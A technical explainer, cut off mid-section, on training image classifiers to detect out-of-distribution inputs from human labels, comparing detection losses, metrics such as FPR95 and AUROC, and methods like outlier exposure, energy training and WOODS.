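# Training Classifiers on Human Labels of Out-of-Distribution Examples: Loss Functions, Detection and Accuracy

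## What does a person's OOD label say about an example?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled pictures of every class until it classifies most of them correctly. Users will eventually give it a picture that belongs to no class on the list, and an ordinary classifier will still return one of its classes because it has no way to decline. Researchers call inputs from outside the source of the training data *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, and OOD detection is the task of catching the ones that the classifier should refuse. In one family of methods, a person looks at a few hundred pictures collected in use and marks those that fit no class, and the developers train on the marks. How much these marks help in training depends on exactly what they record.

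Take a small animal classifier with K = 3 known classes: dog, cat and horse. For a picture x, the network computes one raw number per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x). These numbers are the *logits*, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Training then lowers the *cross-entropy*, which for a picture with correct class y is −log p_y(x). It is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Here are three pictures with made-up logits:

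| Picture | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Softmax probabilities | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% | 6.0 |
| Noisy dog | 2.5, 2, 0.5 | 57.4%, 34.8%, 7.8% | 3.1 |
| House number | 1, −2, −3 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 1.1 |

The clear dog has a cross-entropy of 0.02 and the noisy dog 0.56. The house number has none, because there is no correct y to put into the formula. The network gives "dog" a softmax probability of 94% for the house number, far more than for the noisy dog. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all three doesn't change the probabilities. The house number's logits are all low, but its "dog" logit is still three higher than its "cat" logit. The last column shows the *energy score*, the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, which does reflect their overall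 level. In this example, it puts the three pictures in the order one would want.

### Three kinds of input

The clear dog is *in-distribution* (ID) because it comes from the same source as the labelled training pictures. The noisy dog is *covariate-shifted* because it belongs to a known class, but its appearance has changed. The house number is *semantic OOD* because it belongs to none of the known classes. The classifier should classify both dogs and reject the house number. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction with a driving system trained in sunny weather. A car in the sun is ID, a car in the snow is covariate-shifted, and a deer is semantic OOD.

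All three kinds turn up together in use. Bai and colleagues, whose method goes by the name SCONE, model the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier collects, its *wild data*, as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Here π_c is the proportion of covariate-shifted inputs, π_s is the proportion of semantic OOD inputs, and the rest are ID. An earlier method, WOODS, used only ID and semantic OOD data, which is the special case π_c = 0. Adding covariate-shifted inputs makes the problem much harder, because looking different from the training data no longer means that an input should be rejected.

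The standard benchmark builds this mixture from public datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, as the ID source. They keep half of its training pictures as labelled data and put the other half, without labels, into the wild pool. The covariate-shifted part comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with computer-generated corruptions such as Gaussian noise. For the semantic part, they use several datasets in turn, including SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View. Following SCONE, they set π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, so with SVHN, a thousand wild pictures would contain about 400 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 500 corrupted ones and 100 house numbers. In a real deployment, nobody would know these proportions in advance.

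The three categories don't separate examples cleanly. A noisy photograph of a house number has changed in appearance and also doesn't belong to a known class. Under the definitions, it counts as semantic OOD because class is checked first. ID and covariate-shifted examples differ by degree, but the benchmark separates them by the file they came from.

### What the annotator's answer leaves out

The person who labels a wild picture chooses from K + 1 answers: the K known classes and ⊥, which means "none of these". For the animal classifier, the choices are dog, cat, horse and ⊥. The *labelling budget*, k, is the number of pictures the developers may send for labelling.

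A person writes "dog" for both the clear dog and the noisy dog, so the label does not record whether the picture was ID or covariate-shifted. Bai, Zhang and Nowak acknowledge this in their NeurIPS 2024 paper on the *AHA* method, and they treat ID and covariate-shifted pictures as a single group when deciding which pictures to label.

The mixture formula makes it possible to put a number on the asymmetry. Suppose that the developers pick a wild picture at random from the benchmark mixture and the annotator answers correctly. Before the answer, the chance that the picture is ID is 40%. If the answer is a class name, the chance becomes

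$$\frac{1 - \pi_c - \pi_s}{1 - \pi_s} = \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 44\%$$

A class name therefore gives little information about whether a picture is ID or covariate-shifted. It does establish that the classifier should not refuse the picture, and it supplies a correct class to train on, which may be the more useful of the two for a badly degraded picture. The mark ⊥ is far more informative, raising the probability that the picture is semantic OOD from 10% to 100%.

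An annotator's label doesn't show whether a picture is ID or covariate-shifted. This is easy to miss in the papers, because researchers who assemble a mixture know where each picture came from. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues break down a batch of 100 labelled pictures as 44 ID, 50 covariate-shifted and 6 semantic OOD. An annotator's answers alone would have given 94 class names and 6 marks of ⊥, and the researchers separated the 44 from the 50 using their own records.

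An annotator who has never seen the training data cannot tell whether a picture is covariate-shifted, because that depends on how the picture compares with the training set. Snow is a shift for a system trained on pictures taken in sunshine, but not for one trained on pictures from Norway in January. If asked whether a picture looks unusual, the annotator could easily report visible features such as snow or noise, but not whether they are a shift for a particular system.

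The mark ⊥ is also relative, in this case to the class list. The deer in the driving example is semantic OOD, but "deer" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so an annotator labeling the same photograph for a CIFAR-10 classifier would give it an ordinary class label.

Medical data shows even more clearly that an OOD label depends on the list of known categories. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses SD-198, a collection of skin images in 198 categories, and designates 40 categories as known and the other 158 as OOD. All 198 categories have names, and a dermatologist might well recognise the condition in an image from the 158. The image is OOD only because its category is not on the list of 40. In the paper's design, a physician gives a diagnosis or judges whether the case is within the system's intended scope, and that answer is converted to ID or OOD using the predefined list. If the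 developers later extend the list from 40 categories to 50, some of the old ⊥ labels become wrong, and the labels alone don't show which ones.

The label ⊥ also doesn't indicate what the picture shows or how far it is from the known classes. For the animal classifier, a deer and a house number both get ⊥, even though the deer resembles the known class "horse" and the house number resembles none of the classes.

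### The annotators are simulated

In the main experiments, when the method requests a label, the experimenters' code supplies the one already in the dataset, and no person is asked. *AHA* describes a human assistant who provides a "ground truth label", but Bai and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that the work "does not involve crowdsourcing and research with human subjects". Ye and colleagues describe benchmark annotations as a controlled proxy for feedback from physicians. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* describes no recruited annotators, and its wild pool consists of public datasets, so an example's source already determines its label.

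"Human feedback" in these results therefore means a label that is available on request and correct by the dataset's standard. A picture of a dog in CIFAR-10-C keeps the label "dog" however much noise is added, even when a real person might be unsure and choose ⊥. The published figures are best read as showing how much accurate labels can help, without accounting for real annotators' errors.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

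To refuse anything, the system needs a rule. An *OOD score* is a number g(x) that is higher for inputs that look ID, and the *detector* compares it with a threshold λ:

$$g(x) > \lambda \Rightarrow \text{accept}, \qquad g(x) \le \lambda \Rightarrow \text{refuse}$$

The energy score can serve as g. The SCONE paper uses the opposite sign, so high energy there means OUT. Eleven invented pictures follow, each with the animal classifier's prediction and energy score.

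| Picture | Kind | Predicted class | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | ID | dog | 6.0 |
| Clear cat | ID | cat | 5.2 |
| Clear horse | ID | horse | 4.4 |
| Dog half behind a sofa | ID | cat (wrong) | 2.6 |
| Noisy dog | covariate-shifted | dog | 3.1 |
| Noisy cat | covariate-shifted | dog (wrong) | 2.8 |
| Noisy horse | covariate-shifted | horse | 1.9 |
| Deer | semantic OOD | horse | 3.5 |
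| Brick wall | semantic OOD | cat | 2.2 |
| House number 7 | semantic OOD | dog | 1.1 |
| House number 42 | semantic OOD | dog | 0.4 |

*ID accuracy* is the share of ID pictures that the classifier labels correctly, here 3 of 4, or 75%. *Shifted accuracy* is the same share among covariate-shifted pictures, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Both count all predictions, before the classifier refuses any. Many papers call shifted accuracy "OOD accuracy", which is confusing when the next column of a table covers OOD detection, where "OOD" refers to semantic shift.

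The detection measures treat ID as the positive class. A reader used to smoke alarms or medical tests may expect the reverse, with the odd input as the "positive" finding. Here a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepted, and **a false positive is a semantic OOD input that the detector accepted**. In symbols:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[g(x) > \lambda], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{semantic}}}[g(x) > \lambda]$$

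With the threshold at λ = 4, the detector accepts three of the four ID pictures, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and none of the four semantic OOD pictures, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 makes it accept all four ID pictures but also the deer, which raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 25%.

Each threshold gives a different TPR and FPR, so papers choose one threshold for comparison. *FPR95* is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. In the toy example, the TPR moves in steps of 25 points because there are only four ID pictures, so reaching 95% requires accepting all four, and FPR95 is 25%. Bai and colleagues choose the threshold on the ID test pictures. That is fine for comparing methods, but a deployed system would have to set it on other data and might then accept more or less than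 95% of ID inputs.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random semantic OOD input, counting ties as half. The toy set has 4 × 4 = 16 ID-OOD pairs. The three clear animals each score higher than all four OOD pictures, which accounts for 12 pairs. The half-hidden dog scores higher than the brick wall and both house numbers but lower than the deer, which adds 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 93.75%. A score that ignored its input would have an AUROC of 50%.

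FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID pictures. If the half-hidden dog scored 2.0 instead of 2.6, the threshold would have to drop below 2.0, and the detector would accept the brick wall as well as the deer. FPR95 would double to 50%, while AUROC would fall only to 14/16, or 87.5%. The two measures also disagree in real results. Bai and colleagues report baselines for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels alone, with house numbers as the semantic OOD inputs. Its energy score gives an FPR95 of 35.59% and an AUROC of 90.96%. Its largest softmax probability gives a worse FPR95 of 48.49% but a slightly better AUROC of 91.89%. Which score is better at detection therefore depends on the measure, and a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still accept more than a third of the house numbers.

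Among the thousand wild pictures, a detector using that energy score and its 95% threshold rejects about 20 of the 400 ID pictures and accepts about 36 of the 100 house numbers. The published measures don't show how many of the 500 noisy pictures it rejects. Under SCONE's definitions, the detector should accept covariate-shifted inputs, but TPR, FPR and AUROC compare only ID inputs with semantic OOD inputs, and shifted accuracy ignores rejections. In the toy set, the classifier names the noisy horse correctly, so it counts towards shifted accuracy, but the detector rejects it at λ = 2.5 and no measure counts that as an error. A detector could reject every noisy animal in the pool, half of all the inputs, and still have a perfect FPR95.

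## How can an OOD label be written into the loss?

Cross-entropy needs a correct class, and a label of ⊥ doesn't supply one. Researchers get round this by adding a second term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]}_{\text{classification loss}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{det}}$$

The classification loss covers every picture with a class name, including wild pictures that an annotator labeled "dog" or "cat". The detection loss, L_det, covers the pictures marked ⊥ and, in some versions, the ID pictures too. The loss weight α sets how much detection counts relative to classification. Cross-entropy is a sensible default for the classification loss. It gave more consistent AUROC than three alternatives in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026),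 though that study used no OOD examples in training.

Four detection losses recur in the literature. Most of the work behind them dates from 2018 to 2022, when researchers usually took a whole dataset, assumed that it contained none of the known classes, and trained on it as outliers. Pictures that a person has labelled ⊥ take the place of these outliers in the formulas. Below, x ∼ ⊥ means a picture drawn from those labelled ⊥.

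### A uniform target

Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever a picture is OOD:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j(x)\right]$$

This term is the cross-entropy against a target that gives each class probability 1/K. It reaches its minimum, log K, when all the logits are equal. The test-time score g(x) is the largest softmax probability, which is 1/K when all classes are equally likely and close to 1 when the prediction is confident.

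Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier this way with α = 0.5, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Average AUROC on OOD datasets not seen in training rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Their FPR95 isn't comparable with the FPR95 figures here because it treats OOD as the positive class and so measures false alarms on ID pictures. They removed the CIFAR pictures from the collection, but some of the remaining pictures presumably showed dogs and cats, which a human annotator would have given a class name.

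The uniform target is still in use. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a variant called MixOE, which trains the classifier on blends of an ID image and an outlier.

### Two energy margins

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained the energy score directly. Their loss sets a floor on the score g(x) for ID pictures and a ceiling for OOD ones:

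$$L_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[\max(0,\; c_{\text{in}} - g(x))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[\max(0,\; g(x) - c_{\bot})^2\right]$$

An image adds nothing to the loss if its energy score is on the correct side of its margin. For CIFAR-10, the best floor for in-distribution images was 23 and the best ceiling for OOD images was 5. Liu and colleagues write energy with the opposite sign, so they call these m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. Implementers can take the values from the appendix, because the main text attaches the candidate values to the wrong margins. The energy score also serves as the OOD score at test time.

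Before fine-tuning, one CIFAR-10 picture (ID) had an energy score of 11.19 and one house number (OOD) had 7.11. With margins of 23 for ID and 5 for OOD, the CIFAR-10 picture would incur a penalty of (23 − 11.19)² ≈ 139 and the house number only (7.11 − 5)² ≈ 4.5. For this pair, nearly all of the initial penalty comes from the ID picture scoring too low. That may be why a small weight, α = 0.1, was enough.

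With the same web pictures as outliers, energy fine-tuning gave a mean FPR95 of 3.3% over six OOD datasets, compared with 8.5% for fine-tuning toward a uniform target. Without fine-tuning, the original classifier's energy score gave 33.0%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed.

### An extra class for ⊥

Developers can also treat ⊥ as class K + 1. The network gets one more logit, f_⊥, and the softmax now runs over K + 1 outputs:

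$$p_\bot(x) = \frac{e^{f_\bot(x)}}{e^{f_\bot(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad L_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[-\log p_\bot(x)\right]$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with ⊥ as the correct label. ID images also train the new logit, because any probability assigned to ⊥ reduces the probability left for the correct class. The natural score is g(x) = 1 − p_⊥(x). The largest probability among the K known classes can also be used, and the choice between the two scores matters.

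### A separate ID/OOD output

The remaining option leaves the class logits out of the detection loss. The network gets an additional output d(x), which a logistic function turns into an estimated probability that the picture is ID:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(x)}}, \qquad L_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log q(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[-\log(1-q(x))\right]$$

The score is g(x) = q(x). The two tasks usually share every layer except the last, so the detection loss also changes the features the classifier uses. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an early, related design in the outlier exposure paper. They took an existing network with a separate confidence output and trained that output to be low on outliers. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.9% to 93.7%.

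### One picture under each loss

Suppose the animal classifier gives a fox the logits (2, 1, 0) for dog, cat and horse, and an annotator marks the fox ⊥. The softmax probabilities are about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the energy score is 2.41. The extra-class version also needs a value for f_⊥, and the two-way version needs one for d. The table sets both to 0.

| Detection loss | Loss on the fox | Lowest possible | Direct effect of training |
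|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 1.41 | 1.10 | dog logit falls, horse rises, cat rises slightly |
| Energy margins, ceiling 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Energy margins, ceiling 0 | 5.80 | 0 | all three logits fall, dog the most |
| Extra class | 2.49 | 0 | ⊥ logit rises, the other three fall |
| Separate output | 0.69 | 0 | d falls, class logits stay as they are |

The uniform-target loss equals the energy score minus the average logit, here 2.41 − 1 = 1.41. Moving the logits to (1.5, 1, 0.5) would lower the loss to 1.18 and the "dog" probability to 51%. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, so (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) both minimize it. But the second has an energy score of 11.1, far above the 6.0 of the clear dog in the earlier example. A network trained on a uniform target therefore may not give OOD pictures low energy scores, and the largest softmax probability is the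 detection score that matches its training.

Energy training has the opposite weakness, because it can lower the energy score without changing the class probabilities. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives (−1, −2, −3). This lowers the energy score to −0.59, below even a ceiling of 0, but the probability of "dog" stays at 66.5%. With the published ceiling of 5, the annotator's OOD label on the fox has no effect, because the fox's score of 2.41 is already below it. Margins have to suit the scale of each network's logits, and the toy logits are much smaller than those of the CIFAR-10 network.

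The extra class is closer to energy training than it looks. A little algebra gives

$$1 - p_\bot(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g_E(x) - f_\bot(x))}}$$

where g_E is the energy score over the known classes. The network in effect compares the energy score with a reference level, f_⊥(x), that it computes for each picture. Lowering the fox's three class logits by 3 would raise p_⊥ from 8% to 64%, even with the ⊥ logit still at 0.

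### What the losses estimate

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each loss would produce if training reached its exact minimum. The central quantity is the probability that a picture is ID, given a pile that mixes ID training pictures with the training outliers:

$$p(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x\mid\bot)\,p(\bot)}$$

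The separate output q(x) converges to the probability that the picture is not an outlier. So does 1 − p_⊥(x), since the extra class's output p_⊥(x) converges to the probability that the picture is an outlier.

Energy training takes one more step. Write p for p(in | x) at some picture. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the expected penalty for a score g between them is p(23 − g)² + (1 − p)(g − 5)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

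$$g = 23p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 18p$$

A picture that is equally likely to be ID or OOD should end up at 14. Because g always increases with p, it ranks pictures in the same order as p, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. So if the separate output, the extra class with 1 − p_⊥ and energy training each reached their optimum on the same data, they would have identical detection figures on every test set.

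The uniform target leads somewhere else. Its optimal softmax output is a blend of the true class probabilities and an even spread, which makes the largest softmax probability equal to

$$g(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,\text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The score is high only if the picture is probably ID and its class is clear. With K = 3, a blurred picture of an animal that is 90% likely to be ID, but equally likely to be a dog or a cat, scores 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.333) + 0.333 ≈ 0.48. A sharper picture that is only 50% likely to be ID, but would certainly be a dog if it were, scores 0.67. The uniform target therefore ranks the second picture as more ID-like, while the other three losses would rank the first higher.

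Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where this makes detection fail. A classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin. The coins share a common side but have a different national side for each country, and half of the training photographs show the common side. The best possible prediction for those photographs is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, their uniform target is also 1/K, so the ideal network gives the same output for a chip and for the common side of a coin. A threshold that accepts 95% of coins must then accept every chip, for an FPR95 of 100%. A separate output or an extra class can still separate the two, because chips and coins look nothing alike.

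Milder versions of the coin occur in real classification whenever a known object is too degraded to name with confidence, as the noisy dog may be. Outlier exposure therefore calls for caution where covariate-shifted inputs are common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also reports that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such inputs by over 10%.

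### Why equivalent losses give different results

The equivalence holds at the optimum and for the outliers used in training, but in practice networks don't reach the optimum and they encounter other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with nearly nine million pictures from OpenImages, a public collection, as outliers, and tested them on seven other OOD sources. The table gives the mean FPR95 over all seven, with separate figures for house numbers and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes.

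| Training and score | ID accuracy | Mean FPR95 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, largest softmax probability | 95.2% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Uniform target, largest softmax probability | 95.1% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Energy margins, energy score | 94.1% | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| Extra class, 1 − p_⊥ | 95.2% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 95.2% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
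| Separate output, q | 95.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Separate output, q × largest softmax probability | 95.3% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% |

Every method that used outliers cut the mean error by more than half, and the differences among them are small by comparison. On CIFAR-100, however, all three scores that estimate p(in | x) did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. They were trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 pictures apparently resemble CIFAR-10. Class confidence depends much less on which outliers the developers picked, so combining it with these scores gives some protection, though the same combination fails on the coins.

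Both extra-class rows come from the same trained network and differ only in the score. Changing the score lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 pictures from 72% to 55% but raises it on house numbers from 2.4% to 7.5%. When a paper reports that one loss beats another, part of the gap may therefore come from the score.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the order partly reverses. The extra class with 1 − p_⊥ had the lowest mean FPR95, at 31.1%, compared with 35.0% for the uniform target. Averaged over five combinations of ID data and outliers, the uniform target, the extra class and the separate output all had an FPR95 between 18.4% and 19.6%, whichever score the researchers used. That average didn't include energy training, whose clear advantage in the paper by Liu and colleagues also looks less certain in later tests. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested published networks trained with Tiny Images as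 outliers, the energy version had a mean FPR95 of 9.0% on CIFAR-10, against 8.3% for outlier exposure, though it kept a lead of about two points on CIFAR-100. The two papers used different test sources, which may explain some of the disagreement.

An experiment that used house numbers as the only training outliers is more worrying for human labelling. It resembles a labelling round in which every ⊥ went to the same sort of picture. The separate output reached an FPR95 of 0% on house numbers but accepted an average of 73% of OOD pictures from seven other sources, compared with about two thirds for a classifier trained without outliers. Multiplying q by the largest softmax probability reduced the average to 46%, though just over half of that improvement came from uniform noise, where the error fell from 100% to 0%. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, an overview of the field, explains that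 plain ID/OOD classifiers tend to perform poorly because example outliers do not span the space of possible ones.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend either the extra class or the separate output as the safest choice for an unknown situation, scored by multiplying p(in | x) by the largest class probability. This score still separates the coins from the chips when detection is confident enough, because it doesn't subtract 1/K.

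### Shared layers, loss weights and the labels available

A classifier may discard information that a detector needs. RBC Borealis gives the example of a network that sorts scenes into jungle, desert and snow, and could do so by average colour alone. Its features would then not distinguish a white house from snow, so no detection rule based on them could either. Training the detection loss through the shared layers forces the network to keep more information. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, two separate CIFAR-10 networks, one for classes and one for ID versus OOD, had a combined mean FPR95 of 21.4%, while a single network with shared layers had 16.1%. With the largest softmax probability as the score, without q, sharing layers improved FPR95 from 53% to 29%, although the detection loss did not act directly on the class logits.

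The loss weight α matters more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is easier. With a uniform target, mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 stayed between 14% and 16% for every α from 0.1 to 2. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 52% at α = 0.1 to 35% at α = 1, while ID accuracy barely changed. Setting α too low mainly hurt detection of house numbers and noise, which should be the easy cases.

The choice of loss also depends on what annotators record. If they only mark whether a picture is in scope, as a physician might in the design by Ye and colleagues, the in-scope pictures have no class label. These pictures can still be used to train the separate output and in the ID half of the energy loss, but the uniform-target and extra-class versions cannot use them directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a network with a separate output after keeping class labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. It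 used the rest as unlabelled ID examples and had 86.7% accuracy and a mean FPR95 of 28%. Outlier exposure, restricted to the labelled tenth, had 72.5% accuracy and a mean FPR95 of 86%.

Annotators might instead give a more specific label than ⊥, such as "deer" or the name of an unlisted disease. Developers can then add several OOD classes and sum their probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite earlier work on skin images in which this worked much better than a single OOD class.

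### A 2026 comparison on apple leaves

Most of these results come from small benchmark images. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested the same family of losses on photographs of apple leaves from the Plant Pathology 2021 dataset. Shah kept 15,675 photographs in five classes: scab, rust, frog-eye leaf spot, powdery mildew and healthy. The networks were trained on 8,527 of them and tested on 3,135.

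Shah's only source of OOD training images was ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 varied photographs that other researchers had selected because the images fool ImageNet classifiers. Shah used 1,600 for training and 400 for validation. These numbers are far closer to what people could label by hand than the millions of outliers in the older experiments. The OOD test sets contained cars, textures and flowers, none of which appeared in training.

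Balanced accuracy in the table is the mean of the five per-class accuracies. Each OOD column gives AUROC, then FPR95. Shah doesn't specify whether in-distribution or OOD examples count as positive in FPR95, so AUROC is safer to compare with other work.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax score | 93.4% | 48.2 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 94.2 | 41.5 / 100.0 |
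| Same classifier, energy score | 93.4% | 51.6 / 99.5 | 77.7 / 95.6 | 40.4 / 99.6 |
| Five independent yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1 / 90.4 | 84.4 / 66.0 | 79.4 / 74.5 |
| Explicit OOD class | 94.4% | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3 / 55.1 | 93.3 / 27.6 | 82.6 / 84.7 |
| Energy margins | 92.3% | 93.8 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 23.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 |
| WOODS, on an unlabelled mixture | 91.6% | 77.7 / 85.8 | 87.4 / 59.7 | 76.2 / 84.7 |

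The explicit OOD class detected OOD examples best by a wide margin and also had the best accuracy. The theory doesn't predict a gap this large, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Shah's OOD class was a sixth yes/no output with its own binary loss, whereas the version above uses a softmax over K + 1 classes. Using yes/no outputs without any OOD pictures had already raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. The network with the OOD class also started from general ImageNet weights, because Shah found that adding a class to the trained leaf classifier disrupted its features. Outlier exposure and energy training started from that leaf classifier.

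All three methods trained on the same 1,600 pictures, and each relied on those pictures being labelled as OOD, so they need the same labelling. He is therefore mistaken in saying that energy training doesn't require labelled OOD pictures, which is his reason for treating the explicit class as an approximate upper bound.

Outlier exposure and energy training can be compared more fairly, since both started from the same classifier. Energy training did much better on flowers, with an AUROC of 95.2% against 82.6%, but lost 1.3 points of accuracy. Shah set the floor at the ordinary classifier's median energy score on ID validation pictures and the ceiling at its median on ImageNet-O, rather than copying the margins from Liu and colleagues. About half the pictures in each group therefore began on the wrong side of their margin. This avoids the problem in the fox example, where the label had no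 effect under a ceiling chosen for a different network. Both methods were sensitive to the learning rate. When it was too high, outlier exposure with a high α collapsed towards uniform predictions even on the leaves, and energy training didn't separate ID and OOD scores enough to be useful.

The gains over the ordinary classifier are harder to judge. That classifier's AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in a later analysis. Reversing the sign of the score would change 41.5% to 58.5%, which is close to the later figure. Shah also reports no variation across repeated runs.

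The test images may partly explain the near-perfect detection. Apple leaves from one collection look much alike, and a network could separate them from cars, textures and flowers without learning anything about disease. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a difference in how images are resized can let a network separate ID from OOD perfectly in training and then fail on new sources. The OOD class did transfer to three new sources, so the network learned more than such an artefact, but Shah never tested it on an apple leaf with a disease outside the five classes. An orchard's annotators would have to label that leaf ⊥, and the system would be more likely to misdiagnose it than any other OOD image.

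## How far can training go on unlabelled deployment data?

All the detection losses above need pictures known to be OOD. A deployed classifier collects plenty of pictures for free, but they have no labels showing which ones are OOD. In the benchmark mixture, nine in ten of the unlabelled (wild) pictures belong to known classes.

The crudest approach is to treat the whole pool as outliers. Bai and colleagues tried this using energy training on that mixture, where house numbers were the semantic OOD part. The network detected house numbers very well, with an FPR95 of 0.9%. But its accuracy on shifted images was 20.7%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary classifier, because training had pushed house numbers and noisy images of dogs in the same direction. WOODS, SCONE and SAL are attempts to do better without labels.

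### WOODS: refuse as much as the limits allow

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, began with a simpler pool. A proportion π of it is semantic OOD and the rest is ID. Their method, WOODS, looks for the network that refuses as many wild pictures as possible within two limits:

$$\min_\theta\; \Pr_{x\sim P_{\text{wild}}}[g(x) > 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[g(x)\le 0] \le r, \quad \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] \le \tau$$

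Here g is the energy score, and the detector accepts a picture when g is above 0. The first limit, r, is the largest share of ID pictures that the detector may refuse, and the second, τ, caps the classification loss. In the experiments r was 5% and τ was twice the loss of the classifier that training started from. (The paper's letter for r is α, but it isn't a loss weight.)

Without the first limit, a network could simply refuse everything. The limit works because the ID pictures in the pool come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the detector will refuse both at about the same rate. The share of wild pictures that it accepts is

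$$A_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,\text{FPR}$$

Suppose a pool of 1,000 pictures contains 900 ID pictures and 100 house numbers. The limit allows the detector to refuse about 45 of the 900. After that, it can refuse more wild pictures only by refusing house numbers. It can therefore refuse at most about 145 pictures, including all 100 house numbers. This works without anyone knowing which pictures are house numbers, or even what π is.

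### Turning the limits into a loss

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of refusals, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the counts with σ, the smooth logistic function that the separate ID/OOD output also uses. A wild picture contributes σ(w·g(x)), which is high if the detector accepts it. A labelled ID picture contributes σ(−w·g(x)), which is high if the detector refuses it. They train the slope w along with the network.

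Limiting the average loss on the labelled ID pictures to 0.05 guarantees only that the network refuses no more than 10% of them, because every refused ID picture has a loss of at least 0.5.

To enforce the limits, WOODS uses the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which turns a constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. Let u be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit, negative if it is below the limit. Each limit adds this term to the training loss:

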